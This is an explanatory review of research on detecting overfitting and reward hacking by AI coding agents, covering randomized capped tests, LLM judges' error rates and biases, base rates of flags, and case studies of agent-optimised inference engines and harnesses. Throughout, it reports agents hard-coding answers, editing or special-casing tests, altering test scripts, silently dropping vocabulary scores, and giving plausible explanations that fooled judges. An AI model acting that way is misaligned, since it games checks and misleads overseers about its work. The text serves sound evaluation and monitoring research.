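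Ahmed and colleagues first measured how often a patch that passed the generated test failed the benchmark's hidden tests. With Claude, 50 of 229 such patches failed (21.8%), and with GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed (33.0%). Ahmed and colleagues call the failing patches overfitted, although nobody had yet used the generated tests to revise them. The failures may therefore show mainly that the generated tests were weak, especially as a model that misunderstands the description may make the same mistake in both the patch and the test. The study did not try to separate weak patches from weak tests. OpenAI's audit also found that some of the benchmark's own tests are too strict.

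The next experiment examined whether revision makes overfitting worse. When a patch failed the generated test, the model could change the patch, the test or both, for up to 15 rounds. For Claude, this produced 22 more passing patches out of 220, but 14 of the 22 failed the hidden tests. Among all patches that passed the generated test, the share that failed the hidden tests rose from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o. Of Claude's eight new patches that passed both, one had already passed the hidden tests before revision. Revision also broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five tasks.

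Of the 22 revised patches, 14 failed, a much higher rate than the 50 failures among the 229 original patches. But the revised patches were for tasks where the first attempt had failed, and those tasks are probably harder. A fairer comparison would let the model revise the same patches for the same number of rounds without any test.

One of the revised patches changed how Django, a toolkit for building websites, displays stored data. According to the description, values such as {"foo": "bar"} should appear in JSON format, with double quotation marks. The revised patch did this and passed the generated test. But it displayed an empty placeholder for values that cannot be written as JSON, and it failed the hidden test, which required the ordinary Python form of those values. The description that Ahmed and colleagues quote does not mention such values, so the failure may be due as much to an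 unstated requirement as to overfitting.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried telling Claude only whether the patch had passed the generated test, without showing it the test. Of the 18 patches that newly passed, 13 failed the hidden tests. When they also removed other debugging information, 8 of 14 failed. These numbers are too small to show whether withholding the generated test reduces overfitting, but it did reduce the number of patches that passed that test.

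Finally, they revealed the benchmark's tests to the models and checked whether patches that passed them broke anything else. Claude produced 223 such patches, of which 13 (5.8%) failed the project's older tests. GPT-4o produced 194, of which 22 (11.3%) failed. Good tests prevented many wrong patches but not all. According to the paper's text, Claude solved 243 tasks this way instead of 229, a gain of about 3 percentage points, but the paper's table lists only 210.

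### Tests with a cap on the honest score

All these experiments depend on keeping some tests hidden. CapCode, a method from *Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?*, instead uses randomised tests that no honest program can be expected to pass in full. The principle works as follows:

1. The tester includes some tests whose expected results depend on random choices that the agent cannot work out from the task.
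2. The tester calculates the best average score that a program can reach without knowing those choices. This is the cap.
3. The agent writes its program, and the tester scores it.
4. If the score is well above the cap, the tester treats it as evidence of cheating, because luck is an unlikely explanation.

For example, the leap-year function could have 100 tests. Eighty cover years after 1582, when the Gregorian calendar began, and each has one right answer. The other 20 cover earlier years, and the specification says that a separate coin toss decided whether "yes" or "no" passes each one. A program that applies the century rule passes the first 80 and, on average, half of the other 20, so the cap is 90%.

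Such a program scores 95% or more by luck about 2% of the time, and 98% or more about once in 5,000 tries. A program that contains the answers to all the tests scores 100%, so the tester can flag it from its score without reading the code or running any held-out tests.

The calculation assumes that the agent submits one program and did not use the scores to choose it. If an agent tries 100 programs with independent guesses for the earlier years and keeps the best, that program has about an 88% chance of reaching 95%. It has overfitted even though nobody copied an answer into it, because its advantage would disappear if the tester tossed the coins again. A score above the cap suggests that the program is fitted to these particular tests, but doesn't show whether the cause was hard-coding, leaked answers or repeated selection.

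A score below the cap doesn't rule out memorised answers. Suppose an agent can solve only half of the 80 ordinary tests, and so would score about 50% without memorising. If it memorises the answers to a random half of all 100 tests, its expected score is 75%, well below the cap. Scoring the 20 coin-toss tests separately would help, since the agent should pass about 15 of them instead of the 10 expected by chance. The method also misses heuristic solutions. The function that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4 would stay at the 90% cap if none of the 80 ordinary tests used a year such as 1900.

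*Do Coding Agents Deceive Us?* reports that CapCode detected cheating on several data sets while preserving the models' performance ranking. Models cheated less when trained with a related method, CapReward, which uses a reward designed to discourage them from optimising beyond the cap.

### Checking added tests on a reference solution

A few random tests will usually miss a rare fault, so a tester may want many more held-out tests than a task comes with. A language model can write them cheaply, but if a test is faulty, a correct program can fail it and look overfitted.

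Rajan had a language model write extra tests for 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, mostly to block wrong repairs that the existing tests accepted. At first, only an LLM judge checked the new tests, and it concluded that they had fixed 10 of the 11 tasks. Rajan then ran the tests in eight cases where the judge had said a new test would catch a wrong repair. Only one worked as intended. Six failed on the correct reference solution, and the last could not run in its test file.

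The judge had reasoned about what each test was meant to check and missed errors in the tests themselves. One test expected a function named `escape` to turn HTML codes into ordinary characters, but the function does the opposite. Another passed the same username argument twice, which causes an error in Python whatever the repair does. A third imported a module incorrectly.

Rajan added a step that runs every new test on the reference solution before the judge sees it. If the reference solution fails, the step discards the test and the model writes another. The reference solution failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. If a tester added ten tests with that fault rate to a held-out set, a correct program would pass about four. If it passed every visible test, its measured gap on these ten would be about 60 points, even though it had not overfitted.

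The procedure reported success on 9 of the 11 tasks with the check and repeated attempts. Applying the check to the first set of tests without letting the model try again would have left only three successes. Asking for different kinds of tests on later attempts made no difference, since a plain request for more tests also fixed nine tasks.

The check removes tests that reject the reference solution, but not tests that reject other correct solutions. It would keep the test in OpenAI's audit that imported `get_annotation`, because the reference solution uses that name. Also running the tests on several correct programs by different authors could catch such cases. A test that passes on the reference solution may still not detect the fault it was written for. Rajan's procedure relied on the LLM judge to decide whether it did, although running each new test on the wrong repair would have shown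 this directly.

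## Language models as judges of submitted code

An LLM judge can read thousands of programs and give a reason for each verdict, and it needs no new test cases. But Rajan's judge was wrong about most of the tests it approved, because it reasoned about code without running it. Researchers measure how often judges make mistakes by giving them programs or transcripts that people have already labeled honest or dishonest.

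### Three detection methods on the same programs

*EvilGenie*, by Gabor and colleagues, offers the most direct comparison between judges and tests. It applied held-out tests, LLM judges and a check for edited test files to the same 462 submissions. These came from three agents, each given 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and ten minutes per problem. The agents were OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem statement, a solution file to fill in, the visible tests with their answers, and the script that ran them. It could read and change every file, so cheating was easy.

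Nine of the problems are ambiguous, meaning their tests contradict the problem statement or reject some valid answers. In one, any pair of numbers with a certain property is a valid answer, but for the input 1 the tests accept only the pair 20250126 and 1. A program that solves the problem as stated would almost never print that pair. Codex hard-coded answers to four of the nine ambiguous problems, Claude to three and Gemini to two. The three agents together committed only five reward hacks on the 145 clear problems.

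Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. When the researchers read these programs, they found seven reward hacks, three heuristic solutions and four honest attempts. Each of the four honest programs failed only one held-out test, so a rule that required two failures to flag a program would have cleared them all. It could also clear some hacks, because agents often combined hard-coded answers with a real algorithm that passed many of the held-out tests.

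The held-out tests missed the other seven reward hacks. Four of these passed every test. In one of those four, Gemini altered the test script although its program was correct, and the other three were on ambiguous problems. The remaining three hacks, all by Claude, failed some visible tests as well as hidden ones. Claude had often hard-coded only a few answers, and a rule that flags programs with a high visible score and a lower hidden score cannot detect an unsuccessful attempt to cheat. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions also passed every test.

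Edit detection compares the test files before and after the agent's work. It caught only one of the 14 reward hacks, Gemini's altered script, because the agents left the test files alone in the other 13. It also flagged Gemini's harmless deletions of test files. A tester who only wants a correct score can run the program on a clean copy of the tests, so that the agent's edits to them don't affect the result.

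Gabor and colleagues then compared seven language models as judges on the 308 programs by Codex and Claude. The judges did not see the tests or the transcripts. By their reported rates, the programs included four reward hacks among the 290 for clear problems and seven among the 18 for ambiguous problems.

| Judge | False positives, clear problems | False negatives, clear problems | False positives, ambiguous problems | False negatives, ambiguous problems |
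|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

On clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack, a much better record than the held-out tests had. Gabor and colleagues therefore dropped the held-out tests when they later compared ten models in a common harness. They still consider such tests useful as a first filter that takes little compute, and point out that persuasive text inside a program does not affect whether it passes a test.

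### The strength of this evidence

Only four reward hacks on clear problems support the claim that GPT-5 misses none. A judge that misses half of all hacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Gabor and colleagues report 12 hacks in total, but the numbers in their comparison of judges add up only if there were 11. Their appendix also describes GPT-5's one false alarm as a heuristic solution that the judge called a reward hack, which contradicts the main text.

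Both of GPT-5's misses were on a problem whose test file contained a wrong answer. The programs had a special branch that produced this answer. Someone who knows the tests can see that the branch was written to pass them. The judge was given the problem statement without the tests, so the branch could look like an honest mistake. Other judges also had misses on this problem. Showing them the tests might have helped.

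Two of GPT-5's false alarms are debatable. In these programs, the agent calculated the right number and then checked whether it matched known test values, so that it could print the exact digits expected. Gabor and colleagues consider this harmless formatting. But the same checker might well reject the program's output on new inputs, in which case the program does better on the known tests than on others.

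The boundary between a hack and a heuristic solution affects the results more than any of these errors. GPT-5 classed 4.5% of Claude's programs as reward hacks, and 25.3% as either hacks or heuristic solutions. People reviewed only 27 submissions, including the hacks, while Claude alone had 32 programs labelled heuristic, so most of those labels probably come from GPT-5. Testing the judge's accuracy on heuristic solutions would need labels from someone else.

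The task was also easy for a judge. Each program was a single short file with a complete problem statement, and the judge's instructions listed the kinds of cheating the folder made possible. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger programs with less precise goals.

### Judging changes to large projects

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested this in *ImpossibleBench* with tasks that a program can pass only by violating the task description. They altered tests from two existing benchmarks to contradict the description. In one version they changed a single expected result, for example from 4 to 5, and in the other they kept the original test and added a contradictory copy. They told the agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passed must have broken the instructions. This produces many known positives without anyone having to read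 the programs.

The two sets of tasks are 103 short LiveCodeBench problems and 349 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, each in both versions. For the repairs, Zhong and colleagues discarded any altered test that the original human repair or the unrepaired program could pass. This removed 8.8% of the tests with one changed result and 3.4% of those with contradictory copies. They could not run this check on the short problems, which have no reference solutions. A few honest programs for those problems may therefore count as cheating, which would make the judges' scores slightly too low.

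The judges read transcripts of 193 successful runs on the short problems and 2,371 on the repairs. They caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems. On the repairs, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

One reason for this drop is that a change to a large project can have many legitimate purposes. A branch for one particular input is hard to explain innocently in a contest solution, but in a large project it may support old settings or other code that depends on the existing behaviour. The task description rarely mentions everything the software has to do, so the judge must know the surrounding code to tell whether a given explanation is true. In one case that the judge missed, the agent gave a plausible engineering reason for behaviour that contradicted the task description. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had invented this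 reason or misunderstood the task.

The two sets of transcripts differ in more than code size, so the drop does not measure the effect of size alone. The agents also cheated in four different ways. Some edited the tests, some wrote special cases for them, some changed how the program compares values, and some made its answer depend on how often it had been called. On repair tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs. A check for edited tests would therefore catch most of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, but much less of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3.

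The original tests can reveal some of this cheating without a judge. If an agent writes a special case that returns 5 where the description requires 4, the program fails the original test. If the agent instead edits the test and leaves a correct program, the program passes the original test, but comparing the files shows the edit.

The false positive rate is harder to establish. Zhong and colleagues also gave the judges 2,850 transcripts of successful runs on the unaltered tasks, expecting these runs to be honest. They read some of the transcripts that the judges flagged and found real cheating in most of them. The share of these 2,850 transcripts that the judges flagged is therefore only an upper limit on the false positive rate.

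People also disagree somewhat about what counts as cheating. Gabor and colleagues note that many of the reported cases involved correcting a faulty test, which a user might welcome even though the instructions forbade it. A judge that passes such a run may have noticed the correction but applied a different standard.

### Judging transcripts singly and in groups

The agents in *ImpossibleBench* cheated mainly by getting past tests, but a program can also satisfy a measure of quality in other ways, for example with comments that add nothing or a longer timeout in place of faster code. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a collection of 517 transcripts that covers 54 types of reward hack. Each transcript is a conversation between a user and a coding agent, with an average length of 26 messages.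 Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts from instructions that asked for subtle, realistic hacks. There is no hack in 249 of them, but the model designed many of these to look suspicious. Three software engineers accepted about 81% of the transcripts they checked.

Deshpande and colleagues asked six language models to find the hacks, giving them either one transcript at a time or groups of five or ten. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups. They describe the second figure as the share of hacks that GPT-5.2 found, but by their own definition it is a macro F1 score. To calculate this, one first works out, for the hacked transcripts,

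F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of flags that are right and recall the share of hacks flagged. One then does the same for the honest transcripts and averages the two results.

The 45% score is below the roughly 50% that a coin toss would get on the whole collection, but a judge that never raised a false alarm and caught only one hack in eight would also score about 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved like this on single transcripts, where all its flags were right but it missed most of the hacks. Such a judge is still useful for acting on flags, but not for estimating how common hacking is.

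The judges improved most when the group size rose from one transcript to five, and only a little more at ten. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 34 points from single transcripts to groups of ten. Seeing several transcripts together apparently helped the judges distinguish unusual behaviour from normal work. They also identified the type of hack better when more of the transcripts in the group were honest, which is encouraging for ordinary use, where most work should be honest.

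The judges also identified some types of hack better than others. When they correctly flagged a hack, they usually named its type if the agent had modified tests or targeted particular ones, with scores of 0.6 to 0.95. Scores were between 0 and 0.4 for types that depend on context, such as using leaked information, misusing a tool or manipulating the style of the code. Recognising leaked information, for example, requires knowing what the agent was allowed to see, while an edited assertion is visible in the text. The scores exclude hacks that the judges failed to flag, so they are only indirect evidence of how many of each type the judges missed.

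Deshpande and colleagues read 34 transcripts for each judge to see where it had gone wrong. Judges tended to pass a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the work or if the agent had admitted its shortcomings. They also attributed bad implementations to poor engineering rather than hacking. Describing hacks more precisely in the instructions did not correct this last error.

TRACE does not show how often judges miss the hacks that agents commit on their own, because one model wrote all the transcripts and was instructed to make the hacks hard to see. The newer benchmark *RH-Detect* (2026) includes more natural material. It combines 167 hacking and 167 honest transcripts from MALT, METR's collection of agent runs on software and research tasks, with examples from several other data sets.

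### Judges that reject correct code

An inspector may ask a judge the broader question of whether a program does what its description requires. Judges are often too harsh in answering it. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program, from three benchmarks. They gave five language models the description and one program at a time, without tests, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a repair if the program was wrong.

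The table shows the results for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions.

| Judge | Request | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | verdict and explanation | 58.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | verdict, explanation and repair | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | verdict and explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% |
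| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | verdict, explanation and repair | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | verdict only | 25.6% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | verdict and explanation | 23.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | verdict, explanation and repair | 34.1% | 5.5% |

Requiring a judge to explain itself can make it less accurate. When GPT-4o was asked for an explanation and a repair, it made four fewer wrong acceptances but 77 more wrong rejections. The effect varies between models. Mistral Small, an open model, rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain its verdict, but accepted more than twice as many faulty ones.

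The judges' explanations attributed 48% of about 4,190 wrong rejections of correct programs to a supposed logic error, often without an example that would demonstrate it. In another 14%, the judge added a requirement that was not in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of the rejections may be fair, since a short description can allow a stricter reading than the benchmark's.

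This kind of explanation can at least be tested. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the judge's repaired version on the benchmark's tests and some additional ones. If the original passes them all, those tests don't support the judge's complaint.

These results show that the wording of the question can change a judge's error rates by a factor of several. They are consistent with the low false positive rates in *EvilGenie*, because the judges there were asked to look for cheating rather than for errors in general. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old by 2026 standards, and newer models may do better.

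### Judges swayed by presentation

A judge may also respond to things unrelated to whether the code works. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave judges pairs of answers to the same task, one right and one wrong, and asked which was better. They then added a short note about the first answer, for example about its tone, length or author, without changing either answer. They ran the two smaller judges on every pair in both orders.

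The strongest effects appeared with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model. When given a note about the tone of the first answer, this judge picked that answer more than nine times in ten, whichever program was right. The note therefore raised the judge's accuracy from 61% to 93% when the right program came first, but lowered it from 44% to 8% when the right program came second.

This judge averaged about 53% over the two orders, hardly better than chance, so it had little else to base its verdicts on. Qwen3-4B was more accurate and changed its verdicts less, but its accuracy still rose or fell by roughly 10 points when a note called the first program a refined version of the second. On both tasks that involved choosing between programs, it was generally easier to sway on hard pairs than on easy ones.

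Irrelevant details can also mislead larger models. In a task that required choosing the correct test, a GPT model's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note drew attention to irrelevant features of the right answer. Zhao and colleagues recommend presenting each pair in both orders and reporting how much the verdicts change.

An agent's own explanations may similarly influence a judge that reads transcripts. They are evidence of what the agent was trying to do, but they also present its work favourably. In *ImpossibleBench* and TRACE, judges passed some hacks because they believed what the agent or the user had written. A tester could have one judge read only the code and another read the whole transcript, then look more closely at the runs on which the two judges disagree.

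### Flags when most programs are honest

Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. METR checked GPT-5's runs on RE-Bench and HCAST, two collections of software and research tasks, and found reward hacking in 18 of 789 (2.3%). According to Gabor and colleagues, METR's judge had a false positive rate of 4.6% and a false negative rate of 16.7%.

Suppose that judge examines 1,000 runs, of which 2% are hacks. It catches about 17 of the 20 hacks and wrongly flags about 45 of the 980 honest runs. Of the 62 flags, only 27% are true. With p for the share of runs that are hacks, the general formula is

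share of true flags = 0.833p / [0.833p + 0.046(1 − p)]

The result depends heavily on p:

| Share of runs that are hacks | True flags per 1,000 runs | False flags per 1,000 runs | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 46 | 4% |
| 2% | 17 | 45 | 27% |
| 20% | 167 | 37 | 82% |
| 50% | 417 | 23 | 95% |

A judge can look better in a benchmark than in use partly because cheating is more common in benchmarks. About half the transcripts in TRACE are hacks, and so are exactly half of those *RH-Detect* takes from MALT. On the impossible repair tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of those with contradictory tests and 76% of those with one changed expected result. At such rates, nearly all of a judge's flags would be right even if it wrongly flagged one honest run in 20.

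When hacks are rare, the false positive rate matters more than the false negative rate. If the judge in the example caught every hack, the share of its flags that are correct would rise only from 27% to 31%. If it still missed as many hacks but wrongly flagged only 1% of honest runs, as GPT-5 did over all the problems in *EvilGenie*, the share would be 63%. Gabor and colleagues suggest that METR's false positive rate may be higher because its tasks are more complex or because its judge may not have separated heuristic solutions from hacks.

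The false negative rate of 16.7% is also uncertain. If METR measured it on the 18 hacks it found, the rate represents three misses, and the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 41%.

The result of an evaluation can depend on how the tester treats flagged runs. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts METR classed as cheating counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

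The usual remedy for false alarms is to check each flagged run again. In the example, a person would have to read 62 runs instead of 1,000, but would miss about three hacks among the 938 runs the judge passed. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, describes an automatic version. Simple rules first pick out suspicious transcripts, which an LLM judge then screens for false alarms. The judge's instructions include a warning that most of the candidates are false positives.

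If a second judge had the same error rates as METR's and made its mistakes independently, 87% of the runs that both judges flagged would be real hacks. Both judges would flag only 69% of all hacks, because each misses some. But language models tend to make the same mistakes. The three best judges on TRACE agreed on 90.9% of verdicts, although each made many errors.

The two judges in *BAITBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs. They agreed most often on tasks where the shortcut was a leak in the data, and least often (86.4%) on a task whose data contained no real pattern. A human reviewer also judged a small set of deliberately difficult runs. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of these, and the human reviewer disagreed with both on five of the 23.

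## Case studies of systems that AI agents optimise

A coding agent can spend days revising one system, building on the versions that pass its checks. After hundreds of changes, nobody may have read the whole program, and its developers may know little about it except its score. Several studies from 2026 recorded such runs and then tested the finished systems, read their code, or did both.

### An inference engine rewritten in 480 sessions

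An inference engine is software that runs a trained language model and returns its output. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEIS*, asked AI agents to speed up a small open inference engine, mini-sglang, when it runs the language model Qwen3-0.6B on one request at a time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each worked through 12 chains of 20 sessions. Each session lasted up to two hours and started with the previous session's code and reports. In some conditions, agents also read code from other chains at intervals. The agents could change anything except the scoring scripts.

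A new version had to pass several development checks before the next session could build on it. Its predictions had to stay close to the original engine's, with the same most likely token in at least 90% of positions (88% according to the paper's appendix). It also had to end its answers on its own for four prompts. The agents' score was the engine's speed on nine kinds of request. Xu and colleagues withheld three tests from the agents: eighteen other kinds of request, 660 problems from GSM8K, and 270 questions that require finding a four-digit code in a long text.

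On 100 maths questions, the best engine produced 1,942 tokens per second, 3.27 times as many as the original, and its accuracy on the two held-out tasks hardly changed. But it was 6.28 times as fast as the original on the development requests and 8.54 times as fast on the held-out ones, so neither score predicted the speed-up on the maths questions. Both sets of requests forced the model to write a fixed number of tokens, whereas on the maths questions it could stop when it had finished. The engine guesses several tokens ahead and checks the guesses together, which works best on repetitive text, and forced output may be unusually repetitive. If so, forcing a fixed length inflated the held-out score as well as the development score.

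### Four faults that the evaluation missed

Xu and colleagues revised their evaluation during the project because engines kept passing it with serious faults.

An early version of the test used multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the possible answers. One engine reproduced the original's probabilities on every question but did worse when it wrote out answers to maths problems. An engine reads a prompt in a single pass, then uses different code to write its answer token by token. The multiple-choice test ran only the code for reading, so it could not reveal a fault in the code for writing.

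Another engine could no longer produce the marker that ends an answer. The speed test did not reveal this fault because it always generated a fixed number of tokens, regardless of the marker. When the researchers tried the engine on GSM8K, every answer ran to the length limit. They then added the four prompts that require a normal ending, and fourteen faulty versions in the main runs were rejected for failing them.

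In a third case, the engine saved time by reusing stored information from one request for the next. This worked as long as the speed test repeated the same prompt, but a series of different prompts could make the engine hang. Xu and colleagues added varied requests to the speed test that the agents could run. In a later run, an agent encountered the hang and fixed it without help.

The held-out tests also missed the last fault. Before writing each token, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's final engines left out 59,872 of these scores, about 39% of the vocabulary, and filled in a fixed value instead. Its accuracy on the 660 held-out maths problems fell by 1.36 points, a net loss of nine answers. The standard error for such a comparison is about 1.2 points, judging by the interval Xu and colleagues give for their best engine, so chance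 could easily explain the loss. Both held-out tasks use English prompts and numerical answers, which need only a small part of the vocabulary.

Xu and colleagues found the omission by reading the code, and they classify it as reward hacking. The engine had also failed a development test on 659 other GSM8K problems, but that result was only advisory and did not identify the fault. Someone who knows about the missing tokens can easily design a test that requests text containing them.

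### Faults found by reading and faults found by testing

Xu and colleagues inspected the code of the final engines from all 24 chains. Nine engines calculated scores for only part of the vocabulary, and another skipped the attention step in one layer for certain input lengths. The researchers also flagged five engines whose accuracy differed from the original's by more than 3 points on either held-out task.

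| | Accuracy within 3 points on both tasks | Accuracy outside 3 points on at least one task |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit found skipped vocabulary or attention | 8 | 2 |
| Code audit found neither | 11 | 3 |

Reading the code identified ten of the thirteen suspect engines and the accuracy tests identified five, but only two engines were identified by both. One of the three engines that only the accuracy tests flagged, by Claude Opus 5, lost 28.89 points on retrieval, or 78 of the 270 answers, while doing slightly better than the original on maths.

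Another of the three was 2.39 times as fast as the original on the development requests but 0.77 times as fast on the held-out ones. It used a fast method for inputs up to a certain length and a slow method for longer ones. A reader could find that limit in the code, but to tell how much it matters, they would also need to know how long users' requests are and measure the slow method's speed.

Testing and review both found faults in two engines, one of which lost 29.63 points on retrieval and left out at least 49,152 vocabulary scores. Two related engines left out 49,152 scores and lost nothing on retrieval, so the missing scores probably do not explain the loss. Testing and review therefore seem to have found different faults in that engine.

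A case study like this can show that an engine with a large fault passed a particular test and what exposed the fault, but not how often this happens. All 24 engines came from one program and one goal, and some chains had copied from one another. Two engines each left out exactly 53,072 scores, which may well be the same shortcut counted twice. All ten engines that skipped vocabulary or attention were GPT-5.6 Sol's, but one task is not enough to support a general comparison with Claude. The eleven engines in the bottom left cell may also contain faults that neither method found.

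### Instructions that agents write for later tasks

Agents can also revise a harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code around a language model. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, points out that a correct repair shows success on only one task. Showing that the agent itself has improved requires testing the changed harness on later tasks.

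In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran Claude Code on 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and, after each one, asked it to review the session and propose changes to its harness. Of its 125 proposals, 101 drew on something that had happened in the session.

Only nine of the 38 automatic checks that the agent proposed could have reported a failure in the environment where the agent worked. Most of the others needed tools that were missing, or would run only when the agent committed its changes, which it never did. Someone who knows the environment can find these problems by reading the proposals.

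Reading is not enough to judge other proposals. Treude and Baltes had the agent implement 24 proposals and tested 12 changes, including one they wrote themselves, on later issues from the same projects. Each change was meant to stop the agent from repeating an avoidable action, such as trying a test program that was not installed. Each comparison used five sessions with the change and five without it. In seven of the 13 comparisons, the problem occurred often enough without the change for the result to be informative.

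| Change | Action repeated without the change | Action repeated with it |
|---|---|---|
| SymPy: name the right test command | 5 of 5 sessions | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy: list three tests known to fail | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy: repair a data file and compare failures with a list | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| SymPy: list known failures in two packages | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Sphinx: list known failures (first version) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
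| Sphinx: list known failures (second version) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| pytest: list three tests known to fail | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Only the improvement in the top row is clearly more than luck. If a change had no effect, a difference that large in its favour would arise once in 252 tries, compared with once in 12 for the two Astropy changes.

The Sphinx lists show how a plausible instruction can fail. Each list named two tests that were already failing and described any other failure as new. The agent then ran into old failures that were not on the list and made the comparison that the list was meant to make unnecessary. On an unrelated Sphinx issue, the agent made that comparison in four of five sessions with one of these lists and in none without it. The median session time was 245 seconds with the list and 82 seconds without it.

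Even the successful SymPy change slowed the agent down. The same file also included an instruction to run style checks before finishing, and the median time rose from 88 to 156 seconds. The number of solved tasks differed by at most one session in every comparison. Treude and Baltes picked issues because the targeted problem could arise in them, so the changes would probably help less often on ordinary issues.

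### Comparing harness changes with extra attempts

Searching for a better harness involves many attempts at the benchmark's tasks, and the extra attempts can raise the score even if the harness doesn't improve. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared several methods with the same budget on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Parallel sampling made five independent attempts at each task. Sequential refinement made up to five attempts at each task, revising the previous one each time. Harness evolution spent five rounds revising one harness for all the tasks. The table gives average success rates for three models.

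| Method | Without the benchmark's tests | With the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% |

The figures in the right-hand column are not directly comparable. Parallel sampling could use the tests to pick out a successful attempt, which a user without such tests could not do, while the 69.7% for harness evolution is the success rate of a single attempt. When any success in five attempts counted, harness evolution reached 79.0%, much closer to parallel sampling but still below it. The gain of about 2 points in single-attempt success may be partly selection inflation, since the researchers chose the best harness by its score on the same 89 tasks.

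Wang, Zhu and colleagues also report that the evolved harnesses had only a limited benefit on held-out tasks. Results were generally poor except on long games, where revising the harness separately for each game beat sequential refinement by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set of games, EdgeBench. Those harnesses were scored on the same games they had adapted to, so the result shows that adaptation can work but not that it carries over to other games.

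### Separating overfitting from other gains

To find out where a gain comes from, one can combine code review with new test runs. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the original and the evolved harness with two further versions. One is the original harness with as much computing per task as the evolved one uses. The other is the evolved harness after an AI agent has looked for parts that exploit the benchmark and disabled them, with a person checking its proposals. Writing S for the score on the tasks used in the search, they calculate

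overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved, shortcuts disabled)

extra computing = S(original, more computing) − S(original)

remainder = S(evolved, shortcuts disabled) − S(original, more computing)

In one case, the evolved harness raised the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by 51.4 points on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark. The method attributed 78% of this gain, about 40 points, to overfitting and 11% to computing, leaving a remainder of 11%. One shortcut that several searches found in LiveMath was an answer option that was correct unusually often.

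Ding and colleagues found statistically significant gains in 21 of 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search program. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. They regard the overfitting figure as a lower limit because the audit may miss shortcuts. But the figure could also be too high, because disabling a shortcut that a harness depends on may leave the harness worse than if the shortcut had never existed.

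The most extreme harness was for ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. It grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every task used in the search without calling the language model. It contained a table of 47 objects with their likely locations, and fixed procedures such as taking an object to the fridge to cool it. The audit attributed the whole gain to overfitting. But the harness did no worse than the original on held-out ALFWorld tasks, presumably because those tasks had similar objects and wording. Whether it is overfitted depends on whether it is meant for ALFWorld alone or for household tasks in general, and testing on ALFWorld cannot show how well it would do on household tasks in general.

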